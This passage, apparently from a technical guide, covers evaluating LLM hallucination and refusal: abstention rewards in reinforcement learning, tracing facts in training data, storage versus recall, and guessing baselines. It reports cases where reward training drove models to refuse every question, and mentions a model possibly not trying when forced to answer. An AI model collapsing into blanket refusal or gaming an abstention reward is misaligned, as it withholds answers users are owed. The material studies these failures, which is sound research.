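More recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn the most reward. A typical scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that this can push a model into refusing everything. The training method compares several responses to the same question. If the model never finds the right answer, refusing always scores higher than answering, and such questions are common early in training. Once every response is a refusal, they all earn the same reward and learning stops. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led a model that used search to refuse 99.9% of the time.

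KARL rewards a refusal only if none of the model's sampled answers to that question was right. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Training | Right | Refused | Wrong | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt allows refusal | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 58.8% |
| R-Tuning (examples of when to refuse) | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 42.6% |
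| Fixed rewards (1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 24.8% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 28.1% |

R-Tuning and the fixed rewards led to similar refusal rates, but the model trained with fixed rewards gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is an improvement whatever the cause. The comparison between KARL and the fixed rewards is less clear. KARL's model answered an extra 13% of the questions, 7.8% right and 5.2% wrong, so it is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the reward for a right one.

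The table also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model choosing better which questions to answer and how much came from better answers. When Gao and colleagues trained the same model with rewards only for right answers and none for refusals, it got 56.3% right, far more than before training. Requiring each trained model to answer every question would show how much of the improvement came from better answers.

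*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia et al., 2026) counts a refusal as unnecessary if the model answered the question correctly before it was trained to refuse questions. Gemma-2-9B initially got 77.0% of TriviaQA questions right and 22.0% wrong. Training it to refuse the questions it had got wrong reduced these figures to 64.3% and 6.9%. Teaching it to check its own answers instead reduced them to 74.7% and 10.0%. Compared with the second method, the first gave 10.4 fewer right answers and 3.1 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is a poor trade unless errors are very harmful.

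The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that training with rewards of 1 for right answers, 0.5 for refusals and 0 for wrong answers reduced confident errors, while accuracy on questions the developers had classified as known stayed roughly the same. This would be expected if the model had become better at choosing which questions to refuse, but that interpretation depends on how well the developers identified the known questions.

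Yue and Vance used the same rewards in 814 training runs on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but compared the trained models with a harder standard. They asked the untrained model each question 32 times and had it refuse the questions on which its answers agreed least, matching the trained model's refusal rate. Models trained with the correct answers scored 0.8 points below this simple rule on a 100-point scale. Models trained with two other graders that had good knowledge of the answers scored 0.3 and 1.0 points above it, and both differences could be chance. Training usefully reduced the number of responses needed to decide when to refuse from 32 to one, but the results suggest that it mostly taught the models to use their existing uncertainty and did little to improve it.

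### Better selection or only more refusal?

To judge a new prompt or a newly trained version of a model, a tester should run the two-pass test on the old and new versions and compare the refusal rate, the Refusal Index, and accuracy when the model must answer every question.

| What changed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More refusals, same index, same forced accuracy | The model is more cautious |
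| Higher index, same forced accuracy | The model selects better |
| Higher forced accuracy | The model gives better answers, and may or may not select better |
| Lower forced accuracy | The change damaged the model's answers, or it is not trying when forced |

Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions six times, grading its answers against an answer key. In four of those runs, the model ended up refusing every question. When forced to answer, it got 4% right, compared with 26% before training.

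Any difference in the index needs a confidence interval, which the tester can get by repeatedly resampling the questions and recalculating. The interval will be wide for a model that rarely refuses. If the interval includes zero, the tester should not claim that the new version is better at choosing which questions to refuse. As a second check, the tester can compare the two versions at equal refusal rates, by prompting the old version to be more cautious or withholding its least consistent answers until it refuses as often as the new one. If the old version then gives just as many right answers and no more wrong ones, the new version's only change is that it refuses more often.

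The results also need to be broken down by question type, because a good overall result can hide a bad failure on one type. In one of Yue and Vance's experiments, which used 750 training questions, a strict grader rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, including ones that had not come up in training, but still answered questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right. PopQA makes this breakdown easy because it labels every question with its relation.

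## Checking whether the tested facts were in the training data

Like the tests by Bang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, an adapted SimpleQA or PopQA relies on the assumption that models trained on Wikipedia. That is a reasonable starting point, but it combines four claims, some much safer than others:

1. The developer collected the site. This is close to certain for Wikipedia, which offers its whole text for download. It is less certain for SimpleQA's other sources, especially sites that restrict AI crawlers. A tester can look up SimpleQA's source links in the index of a public web crawl.
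2. The developer kept the page. Developers discard duplicates and text they consider poor, which can include very short articles on obscure subjects. *NanoKnow* (2026) compared questions from two older benchmarks with FineWeb-Edu, a heavily filtered collection of web pages, and had to put some of them in an "unsupported" group.
3. The page stated this fact before the training cutoff. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so a tester can check. The check matters most for PopQA, whose gold answers come from Wikidata and may not appear in the subject's article at all. A fact that appears only in a table can also disappear when software converts the page to plain text.
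4. The fact appeared often enough to learn. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A wrong answer is not an extrinsic hallucination if even one page in the training data supports it, so how often a fact appears matters mainly for interpreting refusals. If a fact appeared once in trillions of words, declining to state it counts as a false refusal, even though refusing may be the best the model can do. Finding a fact in the training data does not show that the model learned it.

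### Page views and links as stand-ins for frequency

Outsiders cannot count how often a company's private training data mentions a fact, so benchmarks estimate this from Wikipedia. PopQA uses the monthly page views of the subject's article. *When Not to Trust Language Models* explains that page views are easy to look up, whereas counting names across billions of words takes a lot of computing or gives noisy results.

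HalluLens uses harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate an article from the others:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x).

Here d(y, x) is the fewest links needed to get from another page y to page x, and pages with no path to x add nothing. Bang and colleagues sorted articles into ten bands by this score and drew 500 from each. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet hallucinated more on the least central articles, as expected if those facts were rarer in the training data. Llama 3.1 405B's hallucination rate stayed about the same, but it refused more of the obscure questions.

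In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested whether Wikipedia page views track how often a subject appears in training data. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) used to train the open OLMo 3 models. The rank correlation between these counts and page views averaged 0.76, but it was only 0.10 among the rarest subjects and about zero for rare people and places.

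The 0.76 correlation is probably too high. For each type of subject, Mozafari and colleagues kept the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned out of 5,000, and leaving out the middle inflates a correlation. The 0.10 is probably too low, because subjects that are all rare differ little from each other. Still, page views seem to separate famous subjects from obscure ones but not to rank the obscure ones, which is what a tester would most want to do with SimpleQA.

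Page views also measure interest in a subject as a whole, while each question tests a single fact. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that page views correlate at 0.70 on average with the probability that 22 models assign to a subject's name. But a model may assign a high probability to a singer's name even if its training data never mentioned where the singer's father was born.

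Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, found that the number of passages mentioning the subject and the answer together predicted a model's accuracy on PopQA better than page views did, and better than counts of the subject or the answer alone. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in how regularly OLMo models encode a relation, such as a country's currency. The joint count correlated at 0.82 with this regularity, compared with 0.66 for the subject count and 0.59 for the answer count.

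Interest in a subject can jump after the training cutoff, so a tester should use only page views from before the cutoff, as Mozafari and colleagues did. Something can also be common in the world but rare in web text. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) found the medical abbreviation AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable") 10,766 times in a set of hospital notes, but only 12 times with its meaning in Dolma, the training data of the early OLMo models.

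### Truth and support are separate questions

An attempt can be true or false, and the training data can support it or not. The four combinations are easiest to see with the question from SimpleQA about who received the 2010 Rosenblatt Award:

| | The training data supports the answer | The training data does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True answer** | The data names Michio Sugeno, and so does the model. No hallucination. | The model guesses Sugeno without having read about the award. A hallucination, if answers need support. |
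| **False answer** | The model repeats the wrong name from a bad web page. Wrong, but not a hallucination under the HalluLens definition. | The model makes up a name. An extrinsic hallucination. |

An answer key shows whether an answer is true, but extrinsic hallucination depends on whether the training data supports it. The error rate therefore includes false answers that the data supports and leaves out true answers that it doesn't support. True answers without support may be fairly common for some PopQA relations. Models can often guess a nationality from a person's name, and they often answer "red" when a question asks for a color.

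*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports a false answer that had support in the training data. A small model, trained on AI-generated advice for students, stated that international students in Australia could get Medicare after living there for some time. They generally cannot, but the training data contained the same false claim with a different qualifying period.

The audit also traced a nonexistent "Bachelor of Medicine at Stanford" to a mention in the training data of an equally nonexistent one at Oxford. This helps explain the error, but a sentence about Oxford is not evidence about Stanford, so the Stanford degree is still a hallucination under the HalluLens definition.

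### Searching for the right answer

If a model's training data is public, a tester can search it for the facts directly. Models with public training data, such as OLMo, Pythia and BLOOM, are less capable than the leading commercial models. The basic search is for passages that contain both the subject and the gold answer.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software to identify the people, places and things mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of training text, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. For each question in two trivia benchmarks, they then counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM's largest model rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% on those with about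 10,000.

Kandpal and colleagues checked their matches by reading one matching document for each of 300 questions. Only 33% of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A single match is therefore weak evidence that the fact was in the training data, though a thousand matches are probably enough. The study also provides no evidence about absent facts, because the researchers dropped every question with no matches, treating the lack of matches as a likely software error.

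Infini-gram, a search engine for training data, takes less compute. It sorts every position in the text by the words that follow, so all copies of a phrase sit next to each other and are quick to count. According to *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), a search takes about 30 milliseconds. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes how to search for two names together. The names must occur within 1,000 tokens of each other, the count is only an estimate if either name occurs more than 500,000 times, and capital letters and spaces affect the result.

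Infini-gram matches exact text, so it misses versions of a sentence that use different words or even a different quotation mark. Its counts are therefore minimums. A failed or badly formed query also returns nothing, so before accepting a count of zero, the tester should search for a sentence known to be in the data to confirm that the tool is working.

Adding alternative names for a subject can find more matches, but it can also make the results less accurate, because a name like "Buffalo" could refer to a city, an animal or a football team. When Gottesman and colleagues searched for exact official names, up to 16% of the passages they retrieved were about something else. This rose to 73% when they ignored capitalization and added alternative names.

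Their own solution was to label the training data in advance. They linked every mention in English Wikipedia, including phrases such as "the team", to a specific subject, and trained 12 small models on the result. At least 97% of the passages they retrieved this way were about the right subject.

These models also provide a direct test of the Wikipedia assumption for PopQA, because they were trained only on Wikipedia. They answered only about 7% of PopQA questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. Larger models with longer training do better, but a fact's presence in Wikipedia does not guarantee that a model can answer a question about it.

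The best evidence for SimpleQA comes from Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. They let models search standard pretraining datasets while answering, and accuracy on SimpleQA rose significantly, even after they removed text that overlapped with the test. The datasets therefore contained answers that the models had failed to give from memory. This supports the general assumption that the facts SimpleQA tests were in the training data, but it does not show which questions that holds for.

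### Searching for the wrong answer

The second search is for the subject together with the model's wrong answer. Few benchmark studies attempt this, but without it a tester cannot tell whether the model made up the answer or repeated an error from its training data.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that seems well suited to checking whether a tested fact was in the training data. It takes a response from an OLMo model and finds word-for-word matches in the training data for the longest and most unusual phrases, usually within five seconds. For the sentence "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", it shows web pages that contain the same words. The search covers 3.2 billion documents, including the data from later stages of training.

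OLMoTrace works less well for short answers. If a model replies with only a name, the tool will find that name in many passages unrelated to the question. The tester would do better to search for the subject and the wrong answer together with infini-gram, then read the passages. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating matches as supporting evidence or as the cause of an answer.

Reading the passages matters even more here than in the search for the gold answer. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) took phrases that had triggered false answers from an OLMo model and measured how often documents with the phrase also contained the false answer. The model tended to repeat a false answer more reliably when it appeared with the phrase more often. A wrong answer is therefore likely to appear near the subject even if no document makes the false claim. For example, a model that names the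 wrong winner of an award may pick someone who presented the award or won it in another year.

A grader can do the first reading. It should get the passage along with the claim, written as a full sentence ("X received the award in 2010"), and decide whether the passage states the claim. A passage that only mentions both names does not count as support.

### What *HALoGEN* found

*HALoGEN* is the best-known attempt to trace errors in this way. Ravichander and colleagues used a different test for each subject to sort errors into Type A (the right fact was in the data), Type B (the data held a false or out-of-context basis) and Type C (neither):

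| Errors | How they assigned the types | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented software packages | Type B if the name appears anywhere in the data | 38% to 72% were Type B, depending on the model |
| Wrong colleges for US senators | Type A if a Wikipedia article with the right college is present; Type B if one of ten sampled documents supports the wrong one | For Llama models, the right college was commonly present |
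| Meetings between historical figures who never met | Type B if both names appear in one document | Type B was rare |

The 38% figure is for OLMo (28 of 73 package names), and the 72% figure is for Llama 3 70B (21 of 29). The OLMo figure is more reliable because OLMo was the only one of the eight models whose training data the researchers could search. For the Llama and GPT models, they searched public datasets that may resemble the actual training data.

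Even OLMo's figure overstates how many of its errors the training data supports. The invented packages included "your_project_directory", which looks like a placeholder from a tutorial. In some of the matching documents, the researchers found names of files in somebody's own project, functions inside other packages, and code in other programming languages. None of these shows that a public Python package with that name exists. Some names belonged to real packages that developers had since withdrawn, and those errors are closer to the outdated Tokyo answer in the Olympics example.

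The result for historical meetings is more convincing. An error counted as Type B if any document contained both names. Few errors met even this very loose criterion, so the models had almost certainly invented those meetings.

A tester applying the HalluLens definition should therefore subtract a Type B error from the hallucination rate only if a document in the data states the false claim. The types can also overlap. In an example from Ravichander and colleagues, the data contains news articles that place Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that place it in Kenya. So the tester should record separately whether the data contains the right answer and whether it contains the wrong one.

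### Correcting the error rate

Suppose an open model attempts 400 questions and gets 200 wrong, an error rate among attempts of 50%. The tester searches for all 200 wrong answers and confirms that the training data states 30 of them. That leaves 170 extrinsic hallucinations, and the rate falls to

(200 − 30)/400 = 42.5%.

The 30 answers stay in the denominator because the model did attempt those questions.

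The corrected rate is only as accurate as the search. If the tester had counted all 30 matches without reading them, and only 10 stated the false claim, the correct rate would be 47.5%. If all 30 stated it but the search missed another 15 that were worded differently, the correct rate would be about 39%.

The rate rises again if the tester also counts correct answers that the training data did not support as hallucinations. If 12 of the 200 correct answers lacked support, the total would be 182 of 400, or 45.5%. This figure is harder to establish, because the tester must show that a fact appears nowhere in the data. The search should also cover other languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) studied 12 languages and found that models answered many rare facts correctly in one language mainly because of what they had learned in another.

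A random sample of the wrong answers is often enough, and it takes less time than checking them all. If the tester checks 100 of the 200 and finds support for 15, the estimate is still 42.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 45% when only sampling error is counted. The tester should report the uncorrected 50% next to the corrected estimate, so that readers can compare the model with others whose training data nobody can search.

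An automatic score based on matching phrases cannot replace this work. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) tested whether the frequency of an answer's phrases in the training data predicts hallucination. Frequency alone was a weak predictor, but it improved prediction somewhat when combined with the model's confidence.

### Removing facts and inventing them

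A search can show that a fact was in the data, but not that the model learned it from the passages found. Kandpal and colleagues tested whether such passages mattered by removing them and retraining. They chose 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and trained a new 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, but changed little on those with few, because the original model had mostly got those wrong too.

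The deletions removed about 30% of the training data and made the new model slightly worse in general, but that would not explain such an uneven drop. So the matching documents matter as a group, even though most of them do not state the answer.

Other researchers avoid the search problem by inventing the facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that it is hard to estimate how common a real fact is, even with full access to the training data. It therefore trained models on several wordings of made-up statements, such as the claim that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The questions never appeared in training, so a correct answer had to come from the statements or from luck.

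*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) used invented facts to study how later training can cause hallucination. It first taught a model two sets of facts. It then trained the model further on questions about one set, mixed with questions about facts the model had never seen, and tested it on the other set. It measured the hallucination induced by the unseen facts as the loss of accuracy compared with training without them.

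The same approach could test the adapted benchmark itself. A tester could invent a set of facts, then train a model on some of them and on false versions of others, leaving the rest out. The tester would then know which answers the training data supports, and could compare the measured error rate with the true hallucination rate. Much of the material for this already exists. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides documents that resemble ordinary web pages but describe fictional events, along with questions and answers. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) added false claims to models' training data and studied how this changed their answers.

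However, invented facts are much tidier than real ones. A real fact may appear in hundreds of documents, some of them vague, outdated or wrong. A small model trained on clean statements may not behave like a large one trained on the web.

### Later training and undisclosed data

A search of the main pretraining data misses the data used in later stages of training. For example, the public infini-gram index for OLMo 2 leaves out the separate mix of text used at the end of pretraining. After pretraining, the model also learns from example conversations and from reinforcement learning on its own responses.

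Reinforcement learning makes it less clear what counts as training data. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on factual questions and rewarded them for correct final answers. The models often made false statements while reasoning, and if the final answer was right, the reward reinforced those statements too. In later multiple-choice tests, the models chose these false statements an average of 4.83 percentage points more often, compared with 0.17 points for false statements on questions outside the training set. Correcting a false statement before answering made almost no difference.

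If a model's own responses count as training data, that data would support a falsehood the model made up and then learned, and repeating it would not be a hallucination. This would defeat the purpose of the definition, so the tester should count only text that came from outside the model and treat a memorized invention as a hallucination. Atmakuru and Goyal measured recognition in multiple-choice tests, so it is not clear how often such inventions would appear in answers to SimpleQA.

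For most commercial models, the training data is secret and the tester can only search a substitute. Kandpal and colleagues provide some support for doing so. They counted matching documents for the same trivia questions in five collections, and the rank correlations between the counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is common in one large collection is usually common in the others. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) used counts from Dolma to study Llama and Qwen models, while noting that nobody knows how much those models' training data overlaps with Dolma.

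A public collection is a better guide to a commercial model's training data for gold answers than for wrong ones. A fact with thousands of mentions in one collection is almost certain to be in another, but a false claim may come from a single bad page that only one developer collected. A match in a public collection makes it more likely that the model repeated an error from its data, but finding no match is much weaker evidence that the model invented the claim. For commercial models, it is better to leave the error rate uncorrected and state the Wikipedia assumption next to it.

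## Telling missing knowledge from failed recall and lucky guesses

Suppose a search has confirmed that a model's training data states where the band Oasis played their first gig, which was at the Boardwalk club. When a tester asks the model about it, each grade can still mean several things:

| Grade | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Correct | The model recalled the fact, inferred it from other facts, or guessed |
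| Wrong | The model never learned the fact, or learned it but failed to recall it |
| Refused | The model never learned the fact, failed to recall it, or could have answered but was too cautious |

These causes don't affect whether an answer is an extrinsic hallucination, because the HalluLens definition compares the answer with the training data, not with what the model learned from it. So a wrong club that the data doesn't support is a hallucination even if the model had stored the right one, while a lucky guess of the Boardwalk isn't, because it agrees with the data.

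Missing knowledge and failed recall have different remedies. More data or a larger model can supply missing facts, while a fact the model has stored but fails to recall may need only a different prompt, more reasoning or better post-training. The cause also affects how harshly to judge a false refusal, because declining to answer is sensible if the model never learned the fact.

### Asking the same question many times

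In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked each of three models (7 to 9 billion parameters) every question six times. They treated a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if all six were wrong, and set aside questions with mixed results.

They then changed the prompts for the known facts. The mildest change asked for "entirely factual and precise" answers, and the harshest put three questions with false answers before the real one. Depending on the model, dataset and prompt, the models got 4% to 24% of the known facts wrong. Even the request for factual answers led to errors on 4% to 12% of them. With this request, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

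Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors on missing facts. Some difference was inevitable, since the researchers had selected the known facts because the models answered them correctly under a plain prompt. The result still shows that better prompts do little for facts a model never gets right.

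This method assumes that a model lacks any fact it misses six times. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three similar models with 1,000 answers per question. Their 1,700 or so questions asked about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. They measured knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

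They calculated K separately with scores from the model's output, such as the probability of generating each answer, and with a probe. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) whether an answer is right. K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The models therefore held information about the right answers that the output scores did not capture.

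For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the gold answer to the list, and in 9% of questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. Chance could explain some of these cases, particularly where a model gave few distinct wrong answers. In one published example, Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, and strongly favored BMW, which has an engine called B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" higher, but it could have done so just because "Volvo" is in the question.

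Even so, the result undermines the assumption that a model lacks a fact if repeated sampling never produces it. A right answer to a hard-to-guess question is good evidence that the model stored the fact, but the model may also have stored facts that it gets wrong in every sample, however many are drawn.

### Adding context and reversing the question

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated storage from recall using only questions and answers, which allowed them to test commercial models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each:

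- Two questions test storage. The model sees the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, then either continues the sentence or answers a question about the fact.
- Four questions test recall without the article. Two ask in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).
- Four questions are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

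Thirteen models answered every question eight times, both with and without reasoning. A model passed a question if it gave more right answers than wrong ones. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either storage question without reasoning, and as known only if it passed all four recall questions.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Reasoning reduced this to 11% or 12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for these models is recall, not storage.

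The size of the gap between storage and recall depends partly on the scoring rules. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question, whether it tests storage or recall, and the results are independent. It will pass at least one of two storage questions 99% of the time, but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. This is close to the published result, even though the imaginary model is equally good at both tasks. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but it still makes the headline figures hard to apply to SimpleQA, which asks each question once. GPT-5's results in the original direction are a better guide. It recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored, so it failed to recall about 17% of them.

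The comparison between directions is also more convincing because the same rule applies to both. GPT-5 recalled only 74% of stored facts when the question was reversed. But in multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than the originals for any of the 13 models. This suggests that the models had stored links they could recognize but often failed to produce.

Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, so a reversed question should reveal more than another wording of the original. Reversal works only if the reversed question has one answer. "Who was born in Sarajevo?" has thousands of correct answers, so most PopQA questions about birthplaces, occupations and religions cannot be reversed.

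The storage test is reliable only if the article's text does not give the answer away. Calderon and colleagues excluded answers that seemed easy to guess from the text, but a passage about a Manchester band could still narrow down the choice of club. Multiple choice is reliable only if the wrong options are equally tempting. With four options in shuffled order, a model that picks at random would pass a question only about 3% of the time, but one that always picks the most famous option could pass whenever that option is right. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* found that models favor popular options, and that correcting for this raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy on one dataset from 48.5% to 57.0%.

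### Giving the model time to reason

If a model answers correctly only after reasoning, it may have recalled a stored fact, inferred the answer or made a better guess. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but not recalled, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps recall, though facts that fail the storage test are probably harder in other ways too.

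In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of SimpleQA Verified correctly without reasoning and about 28% with it. When they replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model still got 26.2% right. Some of the benefit therefore came from the extra computation, regardless of the text's content. About 90% of the questions need only one step, so multistep inference probably explains little of the benefit.

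Recalling related facts also helped. Without reasoning, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. When the researchers gave it the related facts from its own reasoning, including the earlier kings but not the answer, it correctly named Birendra.

Reasoning can also add errors. When all the related facts the model produced were true, 41.4% of its final answers were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. Hard questions account for some of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. A run with reasoning is therefore not simply a more complete measure of what the model has stored.

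Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues also counted how many questions a model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 tries. Reasoning raised this number too, but so many tries can produce lucky guesses, especially for dates. In one example, the model changed the year of an inventor's induction into a hall of fame from 2019 to the correct 2018. The correction could come from better recall or from a lucky choice between neighboring years.

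A wrong answer after reasoning doesn't show that the fact is missing from the model. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reasoning models don't use their best reasoning for recall by default, and training can improve how they reason when recalling facts.

### Internal activations and familiar names

With an open-weight model, a tester can also examine the activations. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that are often interpretable. In Gemma 2, they found some features that respond to familiar names, such as LeBron James, and others that respond to unfamiliar ones, such as the invented basketball player Wilson Brown.

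When the researchers strengthened the main feature for unfamiliar names, the smaller Gemma model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions. The model normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, but it invented details when they strengthened the feature for familiar names. According to a forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress a default refusal.

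This may explain some wrong answers, because a familiar name could suppress the refusal and leave the model to guess when it doesn't know the fact. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) shows that a model can be familiar with a name yet know little about the person. It tested four Polish models on well-known, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Measures of the activations separated well-known names from invented ones almost perfectly in every model (an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00). But the models, from smallest to largest, answered only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of 42 questions about well-known athletes fully correctly.

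A probe for right and wrong answers can also confuse an error with genuine recall when the error comes from a learned association, such as naming an award's presenter as its winner. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly show whether a model is drawing on something it learned, not whether the answer is true.

Probes also depend on their training examples. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) compared 18 ways of checking claims on nine datasets, one of them built from PopQA. Methods that used activations generally beat those that used output probabilities, but the researchers note that trained probes often do worse on material unlike what they were trained on. A tester should therefore train a probe on the same relations as the benchmark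 but on different facts.

### Which PopQA questions are easy to guess

Questions about countries and sports are among the easiest to guess in PopQA, because a place name often hints at the country and a few sports cover most athletes. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that accuracy on these questions was fairly high and depended little on the subject's popularity, which suggests that models were not relying on memory alone. Film titles, by contrast, rarely reveal the director. Accuracy on questions about directors and authors was lower and, in the larger models, rose with popularity, as it should if models have to recall the answer.

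Clues in a name can also mislead. When asked what country Pierre is in, GPT-3 answered France, but the Pierre in question is the capital of South Dakota.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a way to separate such guesses from recall in older models. They checked whether an answer stayed among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. They also looked for clues in the name, tested invented names and used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model had memorized the fact. They applied this to 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier studies had treated as recalled. The model had probably relied on clues such as the form of a name for 510 of them, and 365 were so obscure that it was unlikely to have memorized them. The second figure is less certain because page views are a poor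 guide to whether a model has memorized a particular fact.

Repeating or rewording a question does not catch a guess based on how a name sounds. A model that has learned to match Swedish-sounding names with Sweden will give Sweden as Astrid Lindgren's birthplace every time, whether or not it has stored that fact.

### Estimating a guessing baseline

A tester can estimate how often guesses succeed for each relation:

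1. Find the most common gold answer and calculate the share of questions it would get right. This requires only the answer key.
2. Give each real subject an invented counterpart of the same kind, with a name that seems to come from the same language. Search for the name to make sure that it isn't real.
3. Ask the model the same question about the invented subject, without the option to decline. Count how often its answer matches the real subject's gold answer.
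4. Use the higher of the two rates as the guessing baseline, g.

Other tests use similar baselines. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how many of 36 leading models recognize a name and compares the result with those for invented names. For multiple choice, *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) has the model score the answer options without the question.

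If every wrong answer is a failed guess, the baseline also gives an estimate of the lucky ones:

lucky answers = W × g / (1 − g).

Here W is the number of wrong answers. The next table applies this to invented results for 100 questions per relation.

| | Country | Sport | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Refused | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Guessing baseline | 60% | 50% | 1% |
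| Estimated lucky answers | 30 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Estimated recalled answers | 40 | 40 | 39.7 |
| Error rate among attempts | 22% | 25% | 43% |
| Guesses as a share of attempts | 56% | 50% | 43% |

The model recalls about 40 facts for each relation, but its accuracy ranges from 40% to 70%. Its error rate is lowest for countries, even though it guesses most often there. A tester who relied on the error rate would wrongly conclude that the model makes things up most often about directors.

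The correction is unreliable when guessing is easy. If the baseline for countries were 70% instead of 60%, the estimate of lucky answers would rise from 30 to about 47. The estimate is also too high if some wrong answers are not guesses but, for example, errors repeated from the training data. It is safer to publish the baseline next to the uncorrected score and to leave relations such as country and sport out of the main hallucination rate.

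SimpleQA has no fixed relations, but a tester can group its questions by type of answer. Guesses should succeed more often for years than for people's names.

### The cheapest way to separate each case

Correct, wrong and refused counts cannot separate any of these cases, however many questions the benchmark contains. Each distinction requires something extra:

| What the grades hide | Cheapest addition | What it assumes |
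|---|---|---|
| Whether a wrong answer was an occasional slip or a stable error | Ask the question five more times | The slip is frequent enough to show up |
| Whether a wrong or refused fact was stored | Ask again with the article's text up to the answer, and reasoning off | The text doesn't give the answer away |
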